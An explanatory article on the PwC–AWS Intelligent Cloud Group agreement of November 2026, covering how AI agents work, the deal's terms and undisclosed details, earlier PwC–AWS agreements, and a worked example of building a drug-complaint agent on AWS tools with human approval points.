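# The PwC and AWS Intelligent Cloud Group: Putting AI Agents to Work Inside Companies

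## What is an AI agent, and what do PwC and AWS do?

The Intelligent Cloud Group is a business unit that the professional services firm PwC is setting up with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. The group is meant to help other companies build AI agents into their operations, and to run the resulting systems for them. PwC (2026) announced the three-year agreement behind it on 30 November 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *PwC and AWS form a new group* that it will start in the US, the UK, Germany, Australia and India, and that neither firm disclosed the deal's value. The group has not published any results yet.

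### The loop that makes an agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other programs and data. ("Agentic AI" is the industry's name for systems built from agents.) The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, which on its own mostly produces text. To make an agent, ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of programs it may use. The model writes a request to use one of them, the software runs that program and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished, hits a limit on steps or spending, or reaches a decision that a person must make.

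Suppose a company orders 100 boxes of filters at $40 each, $4,000 in all, but the supplier's invoice is for 120 boxes and $4,800. Somebody has the dull task of finding out why before the company pays.

Fixed automation, which companies have used for decades, handles this with a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. If the two totals differ by more than, say, 2%, the program puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. This is cheap and predictable, but the clerk still has to resolve the mismatch.

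The clerk can paste both documents into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. The chatbot points out the 20 extra boxes and drafts an email to the supplier, but the clerk still has to look up the delivery, send the email and correct the records.

An agent starts with the goal "settle this invoice or pass it to the right person", and might proceed like this:

1. It opens the order and the invoice and finds the 20-box difference.
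2. It queries the warehouse system, which shows that 120 boxes arrived. So the supplier has not billed for goods it never sent.
3. It searches the purchasing department's email and finds a message in which a manager asked for 20 more boxes. Nobody updated the order.
4. The company's rules do not let the agent approve spending above the original order, so it asks the manager to confirm the extra $800, and waits.
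5. The manager confirms. The agent corrects the order, releases the payment, records what it did and stops.

If the warehouse had received only 100 boxes, every step after step 2 would have been different, and the agent would probably have written to the supplier to ask for a corrected bill. The main difference from fixed automation is that no programmer had to write instructions for that case beforehand. Unlike the chatbot, the agent acts on the company's records itself.

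Amazon (2026) describes its own programming agent, Kiro, in much the same way, saying that customers assign it a task and it "will independently figure it out and get the work done". Amazon is describing its own product, but the description does capture the division of labour. Software that uses a model only at one fixed point, for instance to read the figures off a scanned invoice, isn't an agent under the definition above, because a programmer's rule rather than the model decides what happens next.

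Letting the model choose carries a risk, because mistakes can build up over many steps. If a job takes ten steps, each comes out right 98% of the time, and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole job comes out right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Real agents can do better, since the model receives the result of each step and may correct its mistakes. A human check like the one in step 4 can also stop an error before money moves, which matters because a wrong payment is much harder to reverse than a wrong sentence in a chat window.

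### PwC, a network of national firms

PwC sells audit, tax and advisory work, mostly to businesses. Its annual review, *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (2026), puts the combined revenue of PwC firms at $60.2 billion for the year to 30 June 2026, up 3.5% in local currency. The firms have over 360,000 people in 136 countries. A year earlier, PwC (2025) reported $56.9 billion in revenue and 364,000 people.

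Advisory is PwC's largest line of business, at $25.8 billion, and covers consulting on strategy, deals, technology and risk. Assurance brings in $20.5 billion and centers on the audit, an independent check of a company's accounts. Tax and legal work brings in the remaining $13.8 billion. The Intelligent Cloud Group's planned work for clients looks like advisory work.

Many separate firms, not one company, earned that $60.2 billion. Laws in many countries require accounting firms to be locally owned and independent, so PwC is a network of separate legal entities that share a name, methods and certain standards, according to its description of its legal structure. An English company, PricewaterhouseCoopers International Limited, coordinates the member firms but does not own them or serve clients. Neither it nor any member firm can commit another member firm to anything, and each member firm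 is liable only for its own acts.

So an agreement announced by "PwC" does not necessarily bind every PwC firm. The network has some influence over its members through the common policies they agree to follow, but a commercial contract in New York does not by itself oblige the firm in Brazil or Japan to do anything. The list of five starting countries is therefore a better guide to the agreement's reach than the global brand, and the planned expansion across the rest of the network depends on other national firms taking it up. The structure also affects clients. If a German company hires the German firm and the work goes badly, it would ordinarily have a claim against that firm, not against the $60 billion network.

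PwC's audit business adds another constraint, because a PwC firm has to stay independent of the companies it audits. The network's policy treats both acting in a management capacity and giving assurance over the results of PwC's own services as threats to that independence. If safeguards cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the firm must decline the work. There seems to be a fairly clear threat if PwC runs an agent inside a client's payments process and then audits the accounts that the agent feeds. The new group therefore probably cannot sell some of its services to some of PwC's audit clients, though how many clients are affected will depend on the service and on local rules.

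### AWS, computing for rent

AWS rents out computing. A company uses machines in Amazon's data centres over the internet instead of buying its own servers, and generally pays for what it uses: processors by time, storage by volume, and AI models by the amount of text they process and generate. Suppliers count that text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot does for a single answer, because each turn of the loop calls the model again and the software often resends much of the text the model has already processed.

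Amazon (2026) reported that AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $184 billion, compared with sales of $128.7 billion in 2025. AWS's sales in those three months equal about 75% of the whole PwC network's annual revenue. AWS also produced $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income that quarter, on less than a quarter of Amazon's sales. *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, describes AWS as the world's leading cloud provider, with Microsoft and Google closing the gap.

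Amazon makes its own AI models, called Nova, but AWS also sells access to other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. These include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Amazon says that the number of tokens passing through Bedrock grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. This figure is hard to interpret because Amazon did not give the starting amount, and because token use can rise steeply when customers move from chatbots to agents, even if the amount of useful work does not.

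The two firms already work together. PwC in the US has an AWS practice that moves clients' systems into Amazon's cloud, builds data and AI systems there, and places its engineers on clients' teams.

### Managed services, pilots and production

A consulting project usually ends when the consultants deliver a plan or a piece of software and the client takes over. In managed services, an outside firm charges a fee to run a client's system or process continuously, such as payroll or security monitoring. PwC counts managed services as part of advisory, and says it is moving beyond traditional outsourcing towards "continuous transformation and measurable business outcomes". PwC's review includes no measurements to support this.

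Agents arguably suit this arrangement because they need ongoing attention. A supplier may change its invoice layout, the maker of a model may withdraw the version the agent uses, or the client may lower the amount that staff can approve without a signature. Somebody has to notice each change and test the agent again. Somebody also has to handle the cases the agent passes on. A client could do all of this itself, and whether it should pay PwC instead depends on price and on how much skill it wants to keep in-house.

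A pilot is a limited trial, while a system in production does a company's real work every day. In a pilot, the invoice agent might process 200 old invoices, with a clerk checking every answer and the agent unable to pay anyone. In production, it would handle live invoices and have permission to change records. The company would need someone on call in case the agent failed, and a way to process invoices without it.

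A successful pilot is weaker evidence of how an agent will perform in production than it may seem. Suppose the agent handles all 200 trial invoices correctly. By the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), that result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 60 wrong invoices a month out of 4,000. The calculation also assumes that the trial invoices were a fair sample of the real ones, which they often won't be if the team running the pilot picked tidy cases.

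### How many companies and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. The best source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a rotating panel of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. This was slightly faster than businesses had predicted. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later.

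Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the survey questions have changed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives figures of 3.7% for September 2023 and about 10% for late 2025, but the Bureau was then asking only about AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the questionnaire began referring to "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. It was not clear at the time whether this would affect the answers.

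Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, which matters here because PwC's clients include many of the world's largest companies. Willison averaged six successive surveys up to early October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50% to 60%. But the paper also found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions.

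Other ways of counting give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, four of the new group's five starting countries, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the Census. Paying for a subscription is different from having used AI in the past two weeks, and the results depend a lot on which firms are in the sample and who answers for them. For American businesses as a whole, the Census figure is probably the safest to use.

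The share of workers using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to survey data in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Over the same period, the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%.

None of these figures is a count of agents. A firm can answer yes to the Census question whether its agents settle thousands of invoices or one employee used a chatbot to edit an advertisement last week. The share of companies with agents in production must be lower than the share using AI at all, possibly much lower.

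## What did PwC and AWS agree in November 2026?

The three-year deal is a strategic collaboration agreement, AWS's name for a long-term contract with a partner firm to develop and sell services together. The contract is not public, so outsiders can rely only on the firms' announcements and press coverage.

### The work and the industries

*PwC partners with AWS to turn enterprise AI into commercial results* (Umesh, 2026) lists three jobs for the Intelligent Cloud Group. It will update clients' applications, data and cloud systems, build agents into their main work processes, and then run the resulting systems as managed services. The first job may be the biggest for many clients. The invoice agent described earlier has to query the warehouse system and correct the order, and it can't do either if those records sit in an old program that other software can't reach.

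The executives who spoke for the agreement have something larger in mind than an agent for invoices. Tyson Cornell, who leads PwC's advisory business globally and in the US, said that clients increasingly ask "how to make it work across their business and deliver real value", as Dina reports. Ruba Borno, the AWS vice-president in charge of specialists and partners, told Umesh's publication much the same: value comes from "reimagining how a business operates, not just a single task". A company that took this advice might redesign its purchasing so that a manager's emailed request updates the order automatically, and the mismatch never arises. That could well be worth more than an agent that cleans up afterwards. It would also be harder to evaluate, because the company would be changing its rules, its software and its staff's duties all at once, and couldn't easily tell which change had produced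 a saving. (Cornell and Borno both sell this kind of work, so their view of what clients want isn't a neutral one.)

The group will start with pharmaceuticals and life sciences, healthcare, banking and capital markets, and energy, utilities and resources. It probably chose these industries partly because they are heavily regulated and produce many records that somebody has to check.

AWS's page about PwC describes a system for handling quality complaints in drug manufacturing. The system, built on AWS, reportedly cut handling time from 15–20 days to one day and saved the work of about 100 full-time staff. AWS also says processing time fell by 80%, but a drop from 15 days to one would be 93%. The two figures may measure different things, such as days elapsed and hours worked, but AWS doesn't explain the difference. The cost saving of about 40% is a projection.

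PwC will also use AWS's agent tools in its own advisory, tax and managed services work. Audit is missing from that list, although assurance brings in about a third of the network's revenue.

### Government work, except in two countries

Umesh reports that the group will serve the public sector too, but not in the US or Australia, and gives no reason for the exceptions.

A fairly obvious possible explanation for the exclusions is that PwC sold its US government consulting business in 2018 and its Australian one in 2023. These are the two starting countries where PwC gave up that business, and the two that the group leaves out. The connection is an inference, since neither firm appears to have linked the exclusions to the sales.

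It is less clear how the sales would lead to the exclusions. A firm that sells a business often promises not to compete with it for some years. Such a promise could plausibly still bind PwC in Australia, but one from 2018 is unlikely to still bind it in the US. A simpler explanation for the US is that PwC no longer has enough of the staff, security clearances and contracts that federal work requires. Either way, the group can't work for the US government, but it can work for public bodies in the UK, Germany and India from the start.

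### Norfolk Southern

Dina names one early client, the American rail operator Norfolk Southern. A railway doesn't belong to any of the four starting industries, so the list seems to set priorities rather than limit whom the group will serve.

There seems to be no public description of what the group is building for Norfolk Southern. In *Turning Finders into Fixers*, the railway's chief executive, George (2026), calls AI the company's most important technology initiative and describes a digital inspection system meant to shorten the time between finding a defect and acting on it. But George credits the company's own data scientists with using AI to improve safety and reliability, and PwC's project may have nothing to do with inspection. The railway's technology department has a much wider remit, which Norfolk Southern's *Digital & Technology is powering performance, shaping a future ready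 network* lists as safety, efficiency, customer experience and the stability of its core systems across a 22-state network.

The difference matters for judging the group. A mistake by an agent that chases late freight bills can cost money and waste a few hours. A mistake by one that decides which track defects need urgent repair can be far worse, so the railway would need much stronger evidence before relying on it. "Early client" is also vague. Norfolk Southern may have an agent in production, a pilot, or only a signed contract.

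### A PwC unit or a jointly owned company?

The group is almost certainly part of PwC. PwC headlined its announcement "PwC to Establish New Intelligent Cloud Group with AWS", which makes PwC the founder and AWS the partner. Dina also describes a business group that PwC is setting up. Umesh is less clear, saying that both firms will establish the unit and once calling it a "venture", but that is a journalist's word and doesn't necessarily have a legal meaning.

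If PwC and AWS had founded a company together, they would probably have announced it as a "joint venture". PwC (2026) used that term in September 2026, when it announced that its US and Indian firms were forming one to combine their advisory staff and capabilities.

In a jointly owned company, PwC and AWS would each hold shares, contribute money or staff, and divide the profits. Under a collaboration agreement, each company normally keeps its own employees and income. PwC would charge the client for consulting and running the agents, and AWS would charge for computing and AI model use. AWS might then profit from a project that disappointed the client, since it earns money whenever the agents run.

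It is also unclear how much of the group will be new. PwC's existing AWS practice already modernises clients' systems and places engineers on clients' teams, known in the industry as forward-deployed engineers. AWS's page on PwC also lists managed services among PwC's offerings. In September 2025, PwC Australia began selling agent services through AWS Marketplace, AWS's online shop for software and services, including agents that write the code for a data platform from a specification and agents that monitor whether a company is following its own cybersecurity rules. So all three of the group's jobs existed in some form before November. The change may mostly be organisational, with one unit across several countries replacing separate national practices. That could still help a multinational client, which would otherwise deal with several PwC firms that work in different ways.

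### What the firms have not disclosed

Besides the agreement's value, several basic facts appear to be missing from the public record:

- **Staffing.** PwC says it is expanding its team of AI-focused engineers, but there is no figure for the group. Nor is it clear how many of its people will be new hires and how many will simply move over from the existing AWS practice.
- **Control.** It isn't clear who will lead the group, whether AWS engineers will work in it, or who would direct them if they did.
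- **The parties.** It isn't clear which of PwC's national firms have actually signed. The five starting countries are suggestive, but a national firm could take part under some looser arrangement.
- **Money from AWS.** PwC has described an earlier agreement as a "multi-million dollar" one that came with investment from AWS. If AWS is subsidising the new group too, clients would have reason to ask whether PwC's advice to use AWS is independent.
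- **Targets.** There is no published goal for the number of clients, the number of agents in production or the savings that clients should see.

The lack of targets is probably the most serious gap, because PwC presents the agreement as a way to turn spending on AI into "measurable business results". Without a target set in advance, PwC and AWS can choose afterwards which results to report. They will almost certainly have some successes to show by 2029, because any group with enough clients would.

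### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

PwC and AWS have announced agreements of this kind at least twice before.

| | September 2023 | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Not stated | Three years |
| Published figure | About US$800 million of "value to clients" | None | None |
| Countries | 16 | Not stated | Five to start with |
| Main subject | Moving to the cloud, data, cybersecurity, managed services | Generative AI applications for particular industries | AI agents, and the systems they depend on |
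| Clients named | Wyndham | Continental Resources, WellSense | Norfolk Southern |

PwC (2023) announced the first of these on 7 September 2023, so its three-year term would have ended less than three months before the new agreement. It was meant to cover 16 countries, including all five where the new group is starting. PwC also calls the 2026 collaboration "expanded". The new agreement therefore looks at least partly like a renewal, with agents replacing the move to the cloud as the focus.

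The US$800 million is hard to interpret because PwC did not define "value to clients". Suppose a client pays PwC $2 million and AWS $1 million for a project that saves it $5 million. The value could be the $5 million saved, or the $2 million left after paying the two firms. It could also be the $3 million of services the client received, in which case a project that saved nothing would still add to the total. PwC also shifted between calling the figure a "goal" and writing that the collaboration "will allow" the two firms to deliver it.

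Some other numbers in that announcement are also imprecise. PwC mentioned more than 200 projects across the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) in one place, and more than 200 Fortune 500 clients that the "newest collaboration" had already helped in another. The agreement was five days old when PwC's Luxembourg firm issued this text, so most of that work must have begun earlier. The work behind the announcement's most concrete result must also have begun earlier, since an executive at the hotel company Wyndham said that rebuilding the loyalty scheme's systems had already halved the number of missed stays.

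Did the two firms reach the US$800 million? Neither appears to have reported an answer. Patrick Pugh, who leads PwC's alliances, discussed the AWS partnership at length in Channel Insider's *PwC Alliances Head on AWS Partnership, Enterprise AI & More* (2025), more than two years into the agreement, and the figure does not come up. It is also absent from AWS's page on PwC, where AWS counts ten years of partnership and more than 6,000 certifications. (Those certifications are not directly comparable with the 5,200 certified staff that PwC reported in 2023, since one person can hold several.)

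This silence isn't good evidence that they missed the goal, because companies often drop an old target when their strategy changes, as it did here. But it means the 2023 agreement can't serve as a track record for the new one. Pugh told Channel Insider that he advises clients to begin with the outcome they want and decide how they will measure it. PwC and AWS could have followed this sensible advice by publishing what they meant by value and how much of it they had delivered.

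The second agreement was narrower. PwC (2024) announced it on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, while the first was still running. The two firms would build generative AI applications for industries including pharmaceuticals, financial services and energy, all of which are also on the new group's list. PwC would also add a new AWS feature, Automated Reasoning checks, to some of its existing products. The feature uses formal logic to test whether a model's answer is consistent with written rules. PwC planned to use it, for example, to check that model-generated text complied with medical and legal regulations. This promise was more specific than most made in 2026, because an outsider could at least find out whether the products had the feature.

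Matt Wood, then PwC's global commercial technology and innovation officer, was its spokesman for that agreement. He has since become AWS's chief AI and technology officer, and he gave the closing keynote at re:Invent on 3 December 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief*), three days after the new agreement became public. Nothing published suggests that Wood negotiated the new agreement, but his move means that one of AWS's senior technologists knows PwC's business from having worked there.

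Wood's message at the conference also differed a little from the one his old and new employers had just put out together. He told developers under pressure to move AI from prototype to production to "embrace the prototype", arguing that people learn fastest at that stage and that even a failed experiment teaches them something. That is reasonable advice about learning, but a client paying PwC to run agents in production will presumably also want the agents to work.

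### What "largest" can mean without a price

Amazon posted two versions of the news on 30 November, and Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, carried both. One has the headline "PwC and AWS to Accelerate Enterprise-Scale Agentic AI in Largest Collaboration to Date" and repeats the "largest" claim in its first sentence. The other uses PwC's own headline, and its first sentence, as Targeted News Service reproduces it, contains a promise of measurable results but no claim about size.

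"Largest" could mean that the firms expect to sell more together than under any earlier agreement, that AWS is putting in more money, or that PwC is assigning more people. The new agreement starts with fewer countries than the 2023 one, five compared with 16. If "largest" refers to "value to clients", the measure used before, the figure would be above US$800 million, but neither firm has said that it does.

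PwC sometimes publishes such figures. When its US firm expanded an alliance with Google Cloud in January 2026, it put the investment at $400 million over three years, according to *PwC US Expands Google Cloud Alliance With $400m Investment* (Roy, 2026). Investment is different from value to clients, so this figure doesn't help to rank the two deals, but it shows that PwC has no general rule against naming a sum. PwC could have an innocent reason for not naming one this time, most likely that the total depends on how many clients sign up.

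Even a record agreement between these two firms could be a small part of either one's business. If the whole US$800 million of 2023 had been fees to PwC, which is a generous assumption, it would have come to about $267 million a year over three years, or roughly 1% of PwC's current annual advisory revenue. An agreement twice as large would come to about 2% of that revenue, or about 0.3% of AWS's current annual sales if the money went to AWS instead. The new agreement could be many times larger than that, but describing it as the "largest" is not evidence that it is.

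## How is an agent built into a company's work?

Complaint handling at a drug maker is a good example for explaining the group's three jobs, because pharmaceuticals is one of the group's first industries and PwC already sells a complaint system built on AWS. Suppose a nurse phones to report that an injection pen jammed and the patient, who got about half a dose, later felt dizzy. The company has to find out why the pen jammed, whether other pens from the same batch could jam, and whether it must report the dizziness to a regulator.

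The products the group would use for this can mostly only be inferred, because Dina and Umesh describe the AWS tools in the deal in general terms, as "agentic AI" tools or capabilities. Amazon Bedrock is a very likely choice, as is AgentCore, the set of AWS services for running, connecting and monitoring agents. PwC has already built client systems on both. The group may also use AWS Quick, a workspace for employees, and agent OS, PwC's own software for coordinating agents, but this is less certain. PwC is unlikely to have much experience yet with the several relevant products AWS launched at its re:Invent conference (30 November to 4 December 2026).

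### Redesigning the work

The designers first need a map of the process that shows each decision, who makes it and what information it requires. They usually have to get this from the people who do the work, since written procedures tend to leave things out (for instance, that one distributor always puts the batch number in the wrong box). For the jammed pen, part of the new map might look like this:

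| Decision | Who or what decides | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report describe possible harm to a patient? | Agent proposes, safety specialist confirms | The nurse's account |
| Which batch did the pen come from? | Agent | Serial number, batch and shipping records |
| Has the company seen this fault before? | Agent | Past complaints |
| What else should the company ask the nurse? | Agent | Gaps in the record so far |
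| When is a report to the regulator due? | Fixed rule | Date of the call, seriousness of the harm |
| Does the factory need to investigate? | Quality specialist | All of the above |
| Can the company close the complaint? | Quality specialist | The full record |

Only some of these decisions need an agent. Fixed automation can calculate the reporting deadline, but it would process the nurse's account poorly because callers can describe the same fault in hundreds of ways.

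A map can also show where time is spent. *Deploying agentic AI at enterprise scale with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (Williams, Chittor Sundaram and Munsadwala, 2026) describes a system PwC built for a global company whose analysts track its cloud spending. The analysts couldn't write SQL, the language for querying databases, so they sent each question to an engineering team and often waited more than eight hours for the answer. The company had already automated individual reports, but this didn't remove the handoffs between teams. PwC's agent now drafts the query in minutes, though for most of those eight hours, presumably no one was working on the question.

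Complaint handling has similar delays. According to AWS's *Alnylam Transforms Product Complaint Management with Generative AI Using Amazon Bedrock*, the drug maker Alnylam used to need three or four days to process a complaint across time zones, languages and reporting channels. Its new system writes follow-up questions immediately, so staff may find the answers in the record the next morning. In the case of the pen, the system could ask the nurse right away whether she still has it, before somebody throws it away.

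As part of the redesign, the company also has to decide how much the agent may do alone. PwC's *Quality at scale* describes its complaint system, a toolkit for drug and device makers, whose abilities include recognising reports of patient harm, drafting replies and automatically closing complaints about known issues. Closing complaints is riskier than drafting replies because a specialist can quickly rewrite a poor draft, while nobody may look again at a complaint that the system wrongly closed.

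### Getting at old systems and data

The complaint agent needs information from at least four places: the quality system that holds complaint records, the factory's batch records, the shipping records and the database of patient harm reports. Modern programs usually have an interface that other software can query. Older ones may have only a screen for human users, and some records may be scanned paper forms.

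The group's second job, updating software and data, could mean replacing such a program or building around it. PwC's toolkit builds around it, drawing data from the company's existing quality system and sending staff's corrections back there. PwC can also use agents for some of the preparation. PwC Australia sells "discovery agents" that search a company's logs and metadata (descriptions of what its data contains) for risks.

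A company doesn't have to move its data to AWS. In the system that Williams and colleagues describe, the agents run on AWS but get their cost data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. This spared the client a migration, which can take longer than building the agents. The links were also read-only, so an agent's mistake could not damage the records.

A complaint agent can't be entirely read-only, because something has to create the complaint record. Alnylam's system creates it automatically. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent create records and add to them, but not change or delete existing entries.

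Departments may also use the same word differently. The factory might count a complaint as closed when it finds the cause, and customer service when it replies to the caller. An agent that combined the two sets of records would get the number of open complaints wrong. AWS launched a service for this problem, AWS Context, at re:Invent. Kelly (2026) calls it a "living map" of business data in *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents*. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) adds that the service can mark which source is authoritative, covers data catalogues from other suppliers such as Snowflake and Databricks, and follows the company's existing access permissions. People at the drug maker would still have to agree on what "closed" means, which may well take longer than installing the software.

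A more awkward problem is that the old data may be wrong. PwC says that, according to its clients, traditional analysis assigns 70% or even 80% of manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process) to the wrong root cause. PwC presents this as a reason to buy its toolkit, which draws on the manufacturer's historical quality data. But if the figure is even roughly right, many of the root causes recorded in that data are wrong. A system that used these records as examples would learn to repeat the errors, and a test based on them would mark correct answers as mistakes. Specialists would need to re-examine a sample of old cases before the records were used. PwC doesn't explain how the toolkit deals with this.

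### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Without a standard, five agents that each use the same eight systems might need 40 connectors. With MCP, engineers build one "server" for each system and one "client" for each agent, 13 pieces in all.

With the jammed pen, the connection to the batch records would work roughly like this:

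1. Engineers put a small program, the MCP server, in front of the batch records. It offers a tool called, say, "find_batch", with a short description and a list of the inputs it accepts (here, a serial number).
2. When the agent starts, its MCP client asks the server which tools it has and passes the list to the model.
3. The model writes a request to use find_batch with the pen's serial number.
4. The client sends the request to the server, which queries the batch records and returns the batch number, the factory and the production date.
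5. The client adds this result to the model's next input.

This is the same loop as in the invoice example, but the messages follow a standard format. The main advantage of the format is that the drug maker could switch to another model or another supplier's agent without rebuilding the connection to its batch records.

To make a standard connection safe, the company still has to decide which agents may use find_batch and what the server may return to them. The wording of a tool's description also matters far more than in ordinary software, because the model uses it to choose a tool. If the descriptions of find_batch and find_shipment are too similar, the agent may query the wrong system and carry on with a plausible answer.

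### Choosing a model on Bedrock

Because Bedrock gives access to many models through one interface, developers can run the same complaints through several of them and compare the results. Alnylam did this after starting work with AWS in June 2023, and had a prototype within three months. People judged which model was most accurate and scored the answers for comprehensiveness, relevance and clarity. Alnylam chose Claude, Anthropic's model.

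AWS's engineers also used a mathematical measure called cosine similarity. Software converts each of two texts into a list of numbers, **a** and **b**, and calculates

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 if they have little in common. Comparing thousands of answers with reference answers this way takes little computation, but the score measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether they agree. "The pen jammed before the injection" and "the pen jammed after the injection" would probably get a very high score, although only the first means that the patient missed a dose. AWS says that once the system leaves its pilot phase, it will rely on cosine similarity to score accuracy and need people only for exceptions. This seems too weak a check for reports that may involve harm to patients.

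The model's price is probably a minor consideration in a process like this one. Amazon's new Ergo model, designed for programming and multi-step agent work, costs $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output, according to CBINEWS. If the agent calls the model 20 times for each complaint, with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each time, a complaint would cost 23 cents, of which 20 cents is for input. Even a model 20 times as expensive would cost less than $5 per complaint, which is little compared with an hour of a specialist's time. A more expensive model is therefore usually worth paying for if it makes noticeably fewer mistakes.

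Some companies also have to keep certain data on their own premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December that Claude models can now run in AWS AI Factories, sets of AWS equipment that Amazon installs and operates inside a customer's data centre.

### Running the agent on AgentCore

AgentCore supplies most of the software that turns the chosen model into an agent, in separate parts:

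- Runtime runs the agent and keeps it apart from other agents.
- Memory stores what the agent needs later, both within one session and between sessions.
- Gateway makes the company's existing programs available as tools, including through MCP.
- Identity manages the credentials that the agent uses to get into other systems.
- Observability records the agent's steps so that engineers can inspect them.

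Developers no longer need to program the loop themselves. In June 2026 AWS released the full version of the AgentCore harness, for which a developer specifies the agent's model, tools, skills and instructions, and AWS's software does the rest. ("Harness" is the industry's word for the software that surrounds a model and runs its loop.)

A team then has to decide between one agent and several. Williams and colleagues used four specialist agents, which draft database queries, track cost-saving projects, summarise charts and look up IT support records. A fifth, the supervisor, works out what a user wants and passes the request to the right specialist. It also keeps track of the conversation, so an analyst can ask about one team's costs and then ask for "that team's" savings projects. Each specialist runs in its own Runtime, so a fault in one shouldn't stop the others.

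PwC acknowledges that this design has more parts to monitor, that mistakes are harder to trace, and that badly configured networks can make the system slow. For complaints, splitting the work also makes it possible to give each agent access to less information. For example, the agent that searches the batch records doesn't need the patient's name.

In PwC's system, long-term memory keeps users' preferences and earlier queries, which is convenient for an analyst who asks for similar things every week. In a complaint system, such memory could carry a detail from one patient's case into another's. It would probably be safer to store the facts in the quality system, clear the agent's memory after each complaint, and let the agent search old cases when it needs them. The search can match meaning as well as exact words, so that "stuck", "jammed" and "wouldn't click" all bring up the same fault.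 PwC's cloud-cost system already searches this way to match analysts' questions to approved datasets.

During re:Invent, AWS began offering a more complete package, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon describes as Anthropic's harness combined with AWS's security and controls. AWS operates the service, and the agents can plan long tasks, write and run code, and use tools. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), citing AWS's notice of 1 December, reports that the agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account, that the customer sets permissions for each agent and each session, and that AWS's logging services record what the agent does. The service is available in 14 AWS regions, and customers pay only for the model and computing that the agent uses.

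The service could save a team a lot of engineering, but it works only with Claude. AWS has offered a similar service based on OpenAI's technology, also in preview, since about the start of October. A company that wants to be able to change models might prefer to assemble the AgentCore parts itself. Because the Claude service is still in preview, AWS may change it before its full release, so a drug maker would be unwise to run its live complaints on it yet.

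### What agent OS and AWS Quick might add

AgentCore is mainly for agents that a company runs on AWS, but large companies buy software from many suppliers, several of which now sell their own agents. The drug maker might have one agent from its factory software supplier and another from its email supplier. PwC's agent OS is meant to coordinate agents across such systems, so that the complaint agent could send a question about stock levels to the factory agent and wait for the answer.

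According to *PwC expands agent OS to AWS* (Hayes, Supplee and Hood, 2025), the AWS version can use models on Bedrock, extract text and tables from scanned forms, store files, search documents and call tools through MCP. Many of these capabilities are AWS services that any AWS customer can use without agent OS. Its main benefit therefore seems to be coordination between suppliers, and a company that runs nearly everything on AWS might not get much from it. PwC doesn't seem to regard agent OS as essential, since its account of the cloud-cost system mentions AgentCore and LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, but not agent OS.

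AWS Quick is for employees who work alongside agents. *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026) describes a workspace that connects to a company's email, chat, databases and other software. On 30 November AWS added documents, spreadsheets and slides that people and agents can edit together, and ready-made agents and connectors for seven industries. In the jammed-pen case, an agent could draft the investigation report in Quick and mark its edits, and a quality specialist could correct them. The formal approval would still belong in the quality system, where an inspector would look for it.

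### Where a person has to approve

The cloud-cost system is at the cautious end of the range. Its query agent can write only queries that read from approved tables and return at most 50 rows, and it can't run them. The analyst clicks a link that opens the query in a separate program, then decides whether to run it. None of the agents can approve or change anything. Williams and colleagues say this narrow scope helped cautious users adopt the system quickly.

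Alnylam's plan to involve people only in exceptions and the automatic closing in PwC's toolkit are much less cautious. Companies can reasonably choose different levels of caution for different decisions. A good rule of thumb is to require human approval when an action is hard to reverse or a mistake is hard to notice afterwards. For the jammed pen, the agent would need approval to rule out the dizziness as a possible harm, tell the nurse whether to use other pens from the batch, or close the complaint, but not to look up the batch number.

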